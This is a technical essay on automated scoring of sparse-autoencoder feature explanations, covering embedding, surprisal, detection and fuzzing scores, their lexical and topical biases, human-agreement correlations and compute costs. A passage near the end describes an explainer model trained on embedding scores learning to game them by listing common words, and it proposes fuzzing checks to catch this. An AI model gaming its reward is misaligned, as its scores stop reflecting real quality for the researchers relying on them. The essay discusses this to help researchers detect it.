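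Suppose 1% of the random non-activating contexts are from recipes, and two explanations of the feature for units both get 0.80 against the other 99%. One explanation only names the topic, so it gets 0.5 against recipes without units. The other perfectly separates those recipes from the activating contexts, so it gets 1. Their total scores are nearly the same, at 0.797 and 0.802. If half the non-activating contexts were from recipes, the total scores would be 0.65 and 0.90.

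As with the "stop" feature, random contexts also rarely contain the active word in another use, and EleutherAI calls them "a weak signal for precision". This helps lexically biased explanations too, because one that merely repeats the right word will match most of the activating contexts and almost none of the others.

The obvious remedy is to use non-activating contexts that resemble the activating ones. EleutherAI took them from features with similar decoder directions (the vectors the SAE adds to its output when each feature is active). Two such features can be active in the same text, so the evaluator has to check that the feature under test is inactive there. EleutherAI hadn't fully dealt with this and put the results in an appendix. Other passages from the same documents would keep the topic constant, and a keyword search could find contexts that use the active word differently. If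 a feature is active throughout a topic, suitable contexts may not exist, and naming the topic is then the correct explanation.

### Controls that would measure the biases

The evidence for a lexical bias in embedding and surprisal scoring is indirect. Paulo and colleagues compare the scores through correlations and individual features, which can't separate shared words from a shared subject. The search studies used questions about facts and events, and the entrainment studies used facts and opinions, not feature explanations. A direct test would change only the wording of feature explanations, and a few controls would come close to this with little extra work.

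The simplest is to score the same explanation on the same contexts with BM25. For contexts of equal length, the usual formula reduces to

$$\mathrm{BM25}(z,c)=\sum_{w\in z}\mathrm{idf}(w)\,\frac{(k+1)\,f(w,c)}{f(w,c)+k}$$

where $f(w,c)$ is the number of times that word $w$ of the explanation occurs in the context, $\mathrm{idf}(w)$ is larger for rarer words, and $k$ is a positive constant. The AUROC of this score shows how far shared words alone would separate the contexts.

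Suppose an explanation shares one informative word with 30% of the activating contexts and 2% of the others, and no words with the rest. The BM25 AUROC is then (0.30 + 0.98)/2 = 0.64. If the embedding score is 0.66, shared words could account for nearly all of it. At 0.85, something else must contribute, though that could still be the topic. The software should reduce words to their stems before computing BM25, or "cup" in the explanation won't match "cups" in the text. Keyword matching is exactly right for a feature that is active on one word, so a high BM25 score isn't a fault in itself.

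Shuffling explanations between features tests for topical bias only if the features share a topic. Random explanations from other features are mostly about the wrong subject, so they are as easy to reject as random contexts. A stricter test would swap explanations among features that are all active on recipes, such as those for units, ingredients and oven temperatures. If the right explanation doesn't score higher than the swapped ones on average, the score is measuring the topic.

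Paraphrasing can help separate the effect of shared words from the rest of the score. A language model could rewrite each explanation without any of the informative words in the activating contexts, so that "cups, tablespoons and teaspoons" becomes "kitchen measures of volume". If the embedding or surprisal score then fell, that would suggest that shared words had been raising it. The paraphrase may also be vaguer, which would justify a lower score. Detection scores can help check for this, because they hardly changed under ordinary paraphrases in tests by van der Ben and colleagues. If the detection score stays the same and the embedding score falls by 0.1, the change in wording probably caused the drop.

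Testing for insensitivity to the active token requires changing the texts instead. EleutherAI suggested making fuzzing harder by replacing active tokens with synonyms on which the feature is inactive. To apply the same edit here, one would replace "plus" with "along with" in each activating context, run the language model again to confirm that the feature is no longer active, and use the edited texts as the non-activating contexts. The two groups would then have the same topics and nearly the same words. Embedding scores should fall close to 0.5 for almost any explanation that doesn't contain the word "plus". Surprisal scores might separate the groups slightly better, because the unchanged tokens before "plus" get identical gains in both versions, which cancel out when a text is compared with its own copy. An ordinary AUROC loses that advantage because it compares every activating context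 with every non-activating one, so it would be better to count how often an original has a higher information value than its own copy.

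## Comparing texts with each other instead of with an explanation

A low embedding score can mean that the explanation is wrong, that it shares few words with the texts, or that the embedding model misses what the texts have in common. Example embedding scoring drops the explanation and measures whether a feature's activating contexts lie close together in embedding space. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who both worked on the original embedding score, introduced it in the July 2025 preprint of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. The version they published at the ICLR conference in 2026 uses a different embedding model and has very different results. (The conference lists it as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*.)

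Example embedding scoring tests the feature, not an explanation of it, so it can't help anyone choose between explanations. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell its activating contexts from other texts, whether or not anyone can put the pattern into words. *DECODE* (2026), a study of failures in automatic explanation, generates three explanations per feature and scores them with the original method, which can score each one differently. Example embedding scoring would give all three the same score.

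### Two queries and two sets

The design comes from experiments on image models. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), participants saw two query images, one with a strong positive activation for a network unit and one with a strong negative activation. They also saw nine reference images of each kind and had to decide which query image had the positive activation.

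Example embedding scoring replaces the images with 32-token contexts and the participant with an embedding model. The positive query $q_+$ is an activating context and the negative query $q_-$ is a non-activating one. The reference sets contain $N$ other activating contexts $e_i^+$ and $N$ other non-activating contexts $e_i^-$. For each query, the method computes how much closer it is to its own set than to the other:

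$$\Delta_+=\frac1N\sum_i\cos(q_+,e_i^+)-\frac1N\sum_i\cos(q_+,e_i^-)$$

$$\Delta_-=\frac1N\sum_i\cos(q_-,e_i^-)-\frac1N\sum_i\cos(q_-,e_i^+)$$

All the activating contexts in one comparison come from the same decile of activation strength, and the non-activating ones are random. The procedure repeats the comparison with many sets and queries and averages the results.

This example uses a feature active on units of measurement. The similarities are invented, and some of the phrases come from a diagram in the paper.

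| Query | "2000 kg of steel were" (active) | "10 tons of wheat in" (active) | "The dog was walking in" (not active) | "revenue rose in the third quarter" (not active) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2 g of sand" (positive) | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.10 | $\Delta_+=0.32$ |
| "she closed the window" (negative) | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.04 | $\Delta_-=0.10$ |
| "the price of wheat fell" (negative) | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.35 | $\Delta_-=-0.16$ |

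Paulo and Belrose don't say how they compute an AUROC from the differences. The obvious way is to rank all queries by how much closer they are to the activating set than to the other set, which is $\Delta_+$ for a positive query and $-\Delta_-$ for a negative one. The three queries get 0.32, −0.10 and 0.16. The sentence about the price of wheat is closer to the wrong set, but it still ranks below the positive query, so both positive-negative pairs are in the right order.

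If all vectors have length 1, the average similarity to a set equals the dot product with the set's mean vector. The score of any query $q$ is therefore $q\cdot(m_+-m_-)$, where $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the means of the two sets. If the queries and sets are independent draws, then on average

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta_++\Delta_-]=\|\mu_+-\mu_-\|^2$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average vectors of all activating and all non-activating contexts. So the method mostly detects whether a feature's texts have a different centre from random texts. The feature for "plus" is a hard case, because its contexts have no subject in common. Their centre is probably close to that of web text in general, even though a reader could spot the shared word at once.

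Other researchers have measured coherence without a non-activating set. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) uses the average cosine similarity between all pairs of sentences that activate a feature. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) defines the "clarity" of a unit in the same way, and gives a shortcut that avoids comparing every pair. For $n$ vectors of length 1 with mean $m$, the average similarity is $(n\|m\|^2-1)/(n-1)$. These measures have no baseline, so if all the texts in a collection are news reports, any two of them may be fairly similar, whatever the feature does. Example embedding scoring subtracts the similarity to non-activating texts, which removes most of this problem.

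### How well it matched human judgement

The benchmark was intruder detection, in which a person or a language model is given four contexts that activate the feature and one intruder that doesn't, and tries to pick the intruder. Delimiters mark the active tokens in the four contexts and randomly chosen tokens in the intruder. Random guessing is correct 20% of the time.

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a language model with 135 million parameters. They did the human part of the test themselves, on 56 features, and averaged 65%. They took the embeddings from all-MiniLM-L6-v2, which has only 22 million parameters. These are the Pearson correlations in the preprint:

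| Score | With human intruder detection | With example embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| Detection | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 | |

With 56 features, the 95% interval is about 0.25 to 0.66 for the 0.48 figure and 0.74 to 0.90 for the 0.84 figure, so the language model was clearly the better substitute for a person.

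But detection did hardly better than example embedding, at 0.50, although it used a large language model and had an explanation to work from. Detection did not mark the active tokens, and the intruder task depends heavily on those marks. If a feature is always active on "plus", four contexts have "plus" marked and one has some arbitrary word marked, so the task can be solved without reading the rest of the text. Fuzzing, which also shows the marks, reached 0.69. So the low correlation for example embedding probably has more to do with the missing marks than with the size of the embedding model.

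### Strong activations against weak ones

The preprint also reports AUROCs close to 0.5, with a range of 0.64 to 0.70 for the highest decile. These compare two sets of contexts that both activate the feature and differ only in how strongly. The text of the preprint gives no numbers for distinguishing activating from non-activating contexts.

If a feature means the same thing at every strength, its strong and weak contexts should be impossible to tell apart, so an AUROC near 0.5 between two deciles is the correct result.

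At the extremes, however, Llama 3.1 70B picked out one context from the lowest decile among four from the highest 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When it had to find one context from the highest decile among four from the lowest, it did worse than guessing, at around 13%. Example embedding scoring can't show this asymmetry, because swapping the two sets only swaps $\Delta_+$ and $\Delta_-$.

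Paulo and Belrose suggest that the active tokens carry most of the information about which decile a context belongs to, while the surrounding text is similar across deciles. An embedding model whose embeddings mostly reflect the surrounding text would then score close to 0.5.

### Why an ordinary embedding model struggles

This method puts delimiters around the active tokens, whereas the original embedding scoring uses plain text. Paulo and Belrose doubt that an off-the-shelf embedding model interprets the delimiters correctly. The datasets listed for sentence-transformers' *all-MiniLM-L6-v2* support their doubt. They include search queries, questions and answers, image captions and code, and none looks likely to train a model to treat brackets as marking the word to compare.

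Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, avoided the problem by embedding individual tokens instead of whole contexts. They took the tokens on which a unit was most active, added the context words that most affected the activation, and measured how similar all these words were to each other. They report that this measure correlates highly with human evaluation. Such a measure should do well on "plus", because the strongest tokens would all be the same word.

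Comparing contexts with each other also adds noise that an explanation doesn't have. An explanation can describe little besides the shared pattern, but each reference context also has its own subject. Suppose the vector of each activating context combines a direction shared by all of the feature's contexts, with a weight of 0.2, and a random direction for the rest of the text. Non-activating contexts have only the random part, and the space has 50 dimensions. An ideal explanation, whose vector points exactly along the shared direction, would get an AUROC of 0.84. Comparing queries with nine contexts of each kind would get about 0.65, because the random parts of so few contexts don't cancel out. With 100 of each, it would get 0.80. A feature with a low example embedding score could therefore still have an explanation that scores well with the same embedding model.

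### Teaching the model to read the marks

For the ICLR version, Paulo and Belrose finetuned Stella, the 400-million-parameter model used in the original embedding scoring. They trained it on about 300 features that scored above 0.7 on both fuzzing and detection. The features came from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. For each feature, they built 100 groups of contexts, each with one query and nine other contexts of each kind. Training pulled each query towards contexts of its own kind. They also extended the human test to 105 features.

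| Correlation of example embedding with | Without finetuning | With finetuning |
|---|---|---|
| Human intruder detection | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| Fuzzing | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Detection | 0.60 | 0.52 |

The score agrees best with detection before finetuning and with fuzzing after it. We would expect this change if the model had learned to attend to the marks, and it is the best evidence that inattention to the active token caused the weak results in the preprint. The evidence is weaker because the paper doesn't state which model produced the column without finetuning. If it was the 22-million-parameter model, part of the gain may come from model size.

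The finetuned score matches human judgement about as well as the language model's intruder scores in the same table (0.78 against 0.75). (The paper's conclusion still includes the preprint's statement that example embedding agrees less well with people, but the new results contradict it.) Claude 3.5 Sonnet does somewhat better in another comparison, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

Overfitting to the training features is unlikely to explain the gain, since those features came from Pythia-160M, not SmolLM2. On 50 features of Gemma 2 9B, the finetuned scores had a correlation of 0.84 with a language model's intruder scores and 0.90 with fuzzing. The correlations were lower, at 0.67 and 0.84, on 230 features from another transcoder on the Pythia layer that supplied the training data. Neither set has human scores.

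### Could the marks give the answer away?

A model that learns to read marks can also learn to exploit them. Chen, who found such shortcuts in fuzzing, also trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's snippets. The scorer lost 63% of its score on natural stretches of text, and the same architecture trained without explanations still reached 83% of the scorer's score on held-out snippets. Chen didn't test the finetuned Stella, but if its non-activating contexts have more marks than the activating ones, or have them in different places, Stella could separate the two sets without comparing any words.

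A shortcut that worked equally well for every feature would raise all the scores without changing their correlations, but one that worked better for some features could produce part of the agreement with fuzzing if the fuzzing items had the same flaw. Chen proves that marks alone can't help if their number and positions follow the same distribution in both sets, so copying the pattern of marks from activating contexts onto non-activating ones would remove the problem. Another check would be to build a fake feature from correctly marked contexts of hundreds of unrelated features. It should score about 0.5, and a score well above that would mean the model was using the marks themselves.

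Intruder detection is an imperfect yardstick because a judge can sometimes find the intruder by comparing only the marked tokens. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) used it on a model of protein structure, where amino acids take the place of tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the intruder in 34.3% of 5,640 trials, while a rule based only on which amino acids were marked found it in 36.3%. The prompt told Claude to start from the identity of the amino acids, which may have encouraged it to rely on them. The result also may not carry over fully to language, which has many more tokens than the 20 standard amino acids. Still, an embedding model could agree well with intruder detection mostly by comparing the marked words, without capturing, for example, that a feature is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Jedryszek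 and Crook recommend intruders that have the same amino acid in a different setting. The equivalent for text would be to mark "stop" in "bus stop".

### What this suggests about scoring explanations

With ordinary embedding models, embedding scores still disagree with token-level tests after the explanations are removed. The preprint's correlations of 0.46 with fuzzing and 0.58 with detection follow the same pattern as the 0.41 and 0.71 that Paulo and colleagues found for embedding scores of explanations. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from how the embedding model represents the contexts, and that better-worded explanations would only partly help.

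It falls short of proof because the two studies differ in so many other ways that the same pattern could have different causes in each. The explanations described features of Gemma 2 9B, a far larger model than SmolLM2. The embedding model, Stella, has about twenty times as many parameters as the other study's and was given plain text instead of text with unfamiliar marks. The query was a sentence about a pattern in one study and a fragment of web text in the other. One correlation used ranks over 800 explanations, and the other used raw scores over 56 features.

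A direct comparison would use the same features, contexts and embedding model, once with the explanation as the query and once with an activating context. The two scores together would also be more informative about a single feature than either alone. If the activating context scores 0.85 and the explanation scores 0.55, the contexts cluster well and the explanation is probably the problem, so it is worth rewriting. If both scores are near 0.5, the feature may be incoherent, or it may respond to something as simple as the word "plus".

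The finetuning result also suggests that training Stella on pairs of explanations and marked contexts could improve the original method. The marks would indicate which word the explanation has to account for. However, non-activating contexts with random marks would be easy to reject, so the training would need non-activating contexts in which the right kind of word is marked.

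## What the scorers cost and when a cheap first filter pays

Detection and fuzzing scores match human judgments better than embedding scores do, so the main reason to use embedding scoring is that it takes less money and computation. The saving depends on which of the two one measures and on how many explanations of each feature one tests. Surprisal scoring doesn't save money or computation in the same way.

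### Tokens and prices

Paulo and colleagues estimated how many input tokens it takes to test an explanation on 100 contexts, half the number in their own experiments. Embedding scoring takes about 4,000 tokens. Detection takes 17,000 because it uses 20 prompts of five contexts each, and every 850-token prompt repeats about 600 tokens of instructions and solved examples.

Two versions of simulation were priced. The all-at-once version takes its predictions from the probabilities the model assigns at positions in the prompt. The token-by-token version has the model write out every prediction.

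The last column of the table below shows the cost at 2026 prices. For the embedding test, the price is for Cloudflare's *qwen3-embedding-0.6b*, an embedding model slightly larger than Stella, at $0.012 per million tokens. For the other tests, it is for OpenRouter's *Meta: Llama 3.3 70B Instruct*, a newer model of the same size as the original scorer, at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.32 per million output tokens.

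| Test on 100 contexts | Input tokens | Repeated input | Output tokens | Original cost per 100,000 features | Cost at 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 4,000 | | | $50 | $5 |
| Detection | 17,000 | 11,900 | 240 | $588 | $178 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | 14,200 | 249 | $676 | $204 |
| Simulation, all at once | 104,900 | 87,500 | 5 | $3,600 | $1,049 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | 451,000 | 46,700 | $18,700 | $6,463 |

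The original figures are consistent. Prices of about $0.34 per million input tokens and $0.39 per million output tokens reproduce all four Llama costs. Embedding 400 million tokens at $0.13 per million costs $52. The estimate of 4,000 tokens is high, since 100 contexts of 32 tokens total 3,200 and the explanation with its instruction adds perhaps 40.

Prices vary a lot between sellers. OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large* costs $0.13 per million tokens, while OpenRouter's *Qwen3 Embedding 8B* costs $0.01. The Qwen3 model, with 8 billion parameters, is slightly cheaper per token than Cloudflare's model, with 0.6 billion. DigitalOcean's *Gradient™ AI Inference Hub Pricing* lists Llama 3.3 70B at $0.65 per million tokens, and at that price detection would cost $1,121. Detection can therefore cost from 3 to 280 times as much as embedding scoring, depending on the sellers.

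Testing a single SAE with 131,000 features on 200 contexts per feature would cost about $470 with detection and $13 with embeddings, at the prices in the last column. Few researchers would build a filter to save $450. For an SAE with 16 million features, like the one Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, detection would cost about $57,000 and embeddings about $1,500.

Writing the explanations probably costs less than testing them with detection. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of writing them at $200 per million features, which looks too low for rented models. The explainer reads 40 contexts for each feature, or 1,280 tokens, and at $0.34 per million tokens those alone would cost $435 per million features. But even $1,000 would be far below the $5,880 that detection cost for the same number of features.

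### How much computation each test needs

For each token it reads, a model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter. For one explanation and 100 contexts, that gives

$$\text{embedding: } 2\times(4\times10^{8})\times4{,}000=3.2\times10^{12}$$

$$\text{detection: } 2\times(7\times10^{10})\times17{,}000\approx2.4\times10^{15}$$

Detection needs about 740 times as many operations. Much of that is repetition, and a server can avoid it by caching, which means storing its intermediate results for the part of the prompt that never changes. Detection then has 5,100 new tokens to read, and the ratio drops to about 220. (The 240 output tokens add less than 5% to the operations, although models generate text more slowly than they read it.)

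On a processor that sustains $10^{14}$ operations per second, embedding scoring would take 53 minutes for 100,000 features, while detection would take about eight days with caching and four weeks without. For a lab with its own hardware, the relative saving from embedding scoring is therefore far larger than the factor of 11 between the original prices.

Paulo and colleagues point out that a fast method can test explanations on more of a feature's contexts. This would reduce sampling noise, but with 200 contexts, noise makes up only about 5% of the variance in embedding scores. Removing all of it would raise the correlation with detection from 0.71 to at most $0.71/\sqrt{0.95}$, or 0.73. Extra contexts would be more useful for finding rare failures or scoring each decile separately.

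### Embedding each context only once

Embedding scoring can reuse the context vectors, so each additional explanation of the same feature adds only a query of about 40 tokens. Ten explanations take about 4,400 tokens. Detection has to read the contexts again for every explanation, so ten take 170,000 tokens, or 51,000 with caching.

Features can also share contexts. The 10-million-token sample that Paulo and colleagues used divides into 312,500 windows of 32 tokens. Embedding every window once takes 10 million tokens, and the explanations of 100,000 features add another 4 million. The total of 14 million tokens, down from 400 million, would cost less than $2 even at OpenAI's price. With 1,024 four-byte numbers per vector, the window vectors fit in 1.3 gigabytes.

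This only works if all features use the same windows, not windows centred on their own active tokens. The researcher can then rank the entire sample for every explanation. The ranking gives the AUROC without drawing any contexts. It also gives the share of the top 100 results that activate the feature when activating windows occur at their real frequency, which a balanced test set can't measure.

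EleutherAI's delphi library already stores embeddings, which it can search for non-activating contexts that resemble the activating ones, to use as harder negatives. Using the same embedding model to choose the negatives and compute the embedding score would be unwise, because the search picks the texts whose embeddings are closest to those of the activating contexts.

### Surprisal scoring is not a low-compute test

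Paulo and colleagues did not include surprisal scoring in their published cost table, but the number of tokens it uses is easy to estimate. The 70-billion-parameter scorer processes every context twice, so 100 contexts of 32 tokens require 6,400 new tokens, compared with 5,100 for detection.

The estimate assumes caching, which matters even more here. The solved examples in the published prompt contain about 350 tokens by a rough count. Without caching, the model would process them 200 times, bringing the total to around 80,000 tokens. This is nearly five times the total for detection and not far below the total for all-at-once simulation.

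Surprisal scoring generates no text, and the log-probability of a context after the default is the same for every explanation, so the software can store it as a single number. Scoring a second explanation of a feature then takes 3,200 new tokens. If all features share the same windows, one pass over the sample supplies every default value, and even the first explanation of each feature takes only about 3,200. But that is still more than 60% of the tokens detection uses with a model of the same size, and surprisal scores agree much less well with people.

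A smaller scorer with 8 billion parameters would need about a ninth of the computation, but nobody seems to have published surprisal scores for feature explanations from a model of that size. The same change would also reduce the computation for detection, where the drop in scores is known to be small.

Surprisal scoring also can't use models whose providers withhold log-probabilities for the prompt, and neither can all-at-once simulation. Even with open weights, someone has to run the model. EleutherAI's library runs the surprisal scorer locally, although it supports a rented interface for other scorers. At two bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 140 gigabytes of memory for its weights alone. The Llama prices above are for instruction-tuned versions, whereas the published method uses a base model.

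Surprisal scoring may still be worth running as a second check, but it makes little sense as a first filter, so the rest of this section is mostly about embeddings.

### What a filter would throw away

If a researcher discards the half of the explanations with the lowest embedding scores, some of those discarded would have scored above the median on detection. The correlation between the two scores determines how many.

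Let $X$ be the embedding score and $Y$ the detection score, both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If they follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, then

$$Y=\rho X+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable independent of $X$. The point $(X,Z)$ is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The filter loses a good explanation when $X<0$ and $Y>0$, and the directions for which both hold span an angle of $\arccos\rho$ out of a full circle of $2\pi$. Half of all explanations have $Y>0$, so the share of good explanations that the filter loses is

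$$\frac{\arccos\rho}{2\pi}\div\frac12=\frac12-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi}$$

A useless score, with $\rho=0$, loses half of them. The correlation of 0.71 between embedding and detection scores gives a loss of 25%. If a good explanation is one that people would rate above the median, the correlation is 0.32 and the loss is 40%. (These are rank correlations. Converting them to ordinary ones first changes each result by less than one percentage point.)

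A milder filter that discards only the lowest-scoring tenth of explanations is much safer. About 5% of the discarded explanations would have scored above the median on detection, so the filter loses 1% of all above-median explanations. By human rating, about 28% of the discarded explanations would be above the median, so the loss is 6%.

Embedding scores favour explanations that name a topic, so a filter based on them will tend to discard correct explanations of other features, such as the one for "plus". Anyone who then studied only the remaining features would think the SAE had learned more about topics, and less about grammar and single words, than it had.

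### What a two-stage pipeline saves

At the original prices, running detection on 100,000 explanations costs $588 and finds 50,000 above the median. Running embedding scoring on all of them and then detection on the higher-scoring half costs $52 + $294 = $346 and finds about 37,500. The cost per thousand explanations above the median falls 22%, from $11.76 to $9.23.

More generally, let $e$ be the cost of the embedding stage, $d$ the cost of detection on everything, $f$ the share that goes on to detection, and $k$ the share of good explanations that survive the filter. The cost per good explanation changes by a factor of

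$$\frac{e/d+f}{k}$$

For the filter that keeps half, $f$ is 0.5 and $k$ is 0.75, so the saving couldn't exceed a third even if embeddings were free. If human ratings define a good explanation, $k$ is 0.60 and the saving is only about 2% at the original prices and about 12% at the 2026 prices in the table. These figures leave out the cost of writing the explanations. Including it would reduce the savings further because the filter discards half the explanations.

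The mild filter loses almost nothing, but it also saves little. At the original prices it costs $52 + $529 = $581, which saves $7. At the 2026 prices it saves about 7%.

A researcher could also save money by running detection on fewer contexts. Ten contexts per explanation would have cost $59 per 100,000 features at the original prices, about the same as embedding scoring on 100 contexts. Suppose detection scores have a mean of 0.74 and a standard deviation of 0.16 across explanations, roughly as in the test bed of Paulo and colleagues. If errors on different contexts are independent, a score from ten contexts should have a correlation of about 0.76 with the score from 200, slightly better than the 0.71 for embeddings. Its correlation with human ratings should be about 0.46, well above the 0.32 for embeddings.

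This estimate may be optimistic, because detection on 20 texts was unstable in van der Ben and colleagues' experiments. Still, someone who rents models at prices close to the original ones should try a small detection test before building an embedding filter. At the 2026 prices, ten contexts cost $18, compared with $5 for embeddings, and on one's own hardware the gap in computation is still about 22-fold with caching.

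An embedding filter is more attractive for choosing which explanations to refine than for choosing which to delete. Paulo and colleagues recommend embedding scores for iterating quickly on explanations and for broadly separating features with bad explanations from those with good ones, "so that they can be refined." If a correct explanation gets a low score, the only harm is an unnecessary second attempt, provided that the pipeline keeps the first explanation and uses a better test to choose between the two.

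### Choosing among candidates and training an explainer

Reusing embeddings helps most when there are many explanations of each feature. Suppose an explainer writes ten, and the researcher keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores are normally distributed, the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If the score has a correlation of $\rho$ with quality, the chosen explanation's quality is on average only $1.54\rho$ standard deviations above the mean, or 0.49 for a correlation of 0.32.

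A share $\rho^2$ of the winner's gain in score reflects better quality, which is 10% for a correlation of 0.32 and 50% for one of 0.71. The rest comes from noise and from anything else that raises the score, such as listing words that appear in the texts. These percentages are right only if the correlations across features also hold among explanations of one feature, which nobody has measured.

It is safer to use embeddings to narrow the ten candidates to three, then use detection to choose among them. At the original prices, this would cost about $1,820 per 100,000 features, compared with $5,880 for running detection on all ten. The three remaining candidates may share the same fault, so it would help to include one chosen at random.

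Paulo and colleagues also suggest using scores as a training signal for explainers. Suppose training runs for ten rounds, and each round tests eight new explanations for each of 10,000 features, for a total of 800,000 tests. Embedding scoring would need 40 million tokens for the contexts and 32 million for the queries, which would cost about $9 at $0.13 per million tokens. Detection would cost about $4,700.

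Training an explainer on a score optimizes for that score much harder than picking the best of ten explanations does. An explainer rewarded for embedding similarity may learn to list the most common words in its examples or name their subject, whether or not either explains the feature. Random non-activating contexts would do little to discourage this, and a surprisal reward could encourage similar behavior.

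The researcher could watch for this by running fuzzing on a few hundred explanations after each round, using contexts that weren't given to the explainer. If the embedding score keeps rising while the fuzzing score stays flat or falls, the explainer is probably exploiting the embedding model. Fuzzing 500 explanations on 100 contexts costs only about $3.40 at the original prices. A length penalty could also discourage long word lists. Paulo and colleagues note that current scores ignore length and plan to include it in future ones, because they think shorter explanations are generally more useful.

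Researchers often select the ten or twenty highest-scoring features for closer study. Van der Ben and colleagues tested whether a new random draw of examples would lead to the same selection. For simulation and detection, the overlap between the top ten features from the two draws was near or below chance. Average scores were fairly stable across most of their other comparisons, so someone who looked only at averages could miss the instability in the top ten.

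Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating an evaluation with several draws before relying on it. With stored vectors, ten draws add almost no compute to embedding scoring. They would show whether the embedding scores are stable, but not whether they are right. Comparing the embeddings of explanations from different runs also takes little compute, but this check failed in their experiments because the embeddings were very similar even when the explanations' scores differed widely.

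### Who uses these scores

Few evaluations since 2025 seem to have adopted either method, though DECODE used embedding scoring. Van der Ben and colleagues used neither, but they added purity to the three judged scores. Purity measures whether a feature's high activations occur only with the concept in its explanation. The example command in EleutherAI's documentation for delphi runs only detection.

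*Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) also used neither embedding nor surprisal scoring. It replaces free-form explanations with a small formal language, in which "[:field color:]" stands for any colour word, and compares the two kinds of explanation on six measures, including detection and fuzzing, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Embedding scoring would have been questionable here because an embedding model has probably seen few queries in such a notation, so a difference in scores could reflect the notation rather than the accuracy of the explanation. The same concern applies to any comparison between explainers that write in very different styles.

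Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) make a related use of embeddings in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They trained SAEs on the average activation over a whole conversation turn, instead of the activation at each token, and wanted to know whether the features described the turn more completely. Claude wrote a summary of each turn with 24 fields, covering things like content and voice. A Claude model then judged which SAE's feature descriptions covered the summary best.

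Because such judgements depend on the prompt, Der and colleagues added a measure without a judge. They embedded the fields and the feature descriptions with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, then averaged each field's cosine similarity to the few closest descriptions. Unlike embedding scoring, this measure compares descriptions with a summary rather than with activating and non-activating contexts. Both methods are appealing because they take little compute and give the same answer every time.

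The comparison covers five ways of producing a list of features. Average rank comes from a test in which the judge ordered all five lists at once, and a lower rank is better.

| Feature list | Pairwise wins, by judge | Average rank, by judge | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | 87.9% | 2.03 | 0.663 |
| Per-token, strongest activation | 67.0% | 2.47 | 0.617 |
| Per-token, summed activation | 60.2% | 2.36 | 0.647 |
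| Nested, summed activation | 31.5% | 3.36 | 0.658 |
| Nested, strongest activation | 3.4% | 4.79 | 0.640 |

The "nested" SAE learns both kinds of feature at once. The turn-averaged features rank first on all three measures, which is what Der and colleagues wanted to confirm, but much of the remaining order differs between measures. The list that came second in the pairwise comparisons has the lowest embedding similarity, and the one that came fourth has the second highest. The rank correlation between the two judged measures is 0.9, while the embedding measure's correlations with them are 0.3 and 0.5.

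Five lists are too few to estimate a correlation well, but the direction of the disagreement is familiar. The per-token list built from the strongest activations was also the best at identifying which of ten texts a set of features came from, at 95.0%. Der and colleagues attribute this to descriptions that refer to specific words. Those details seem to matter little when an embedding model compares the descriptions with broad summary fields. The turn-averaged descriptions are written in broad terms, so their style could explain part of their lead on the embedding measure.
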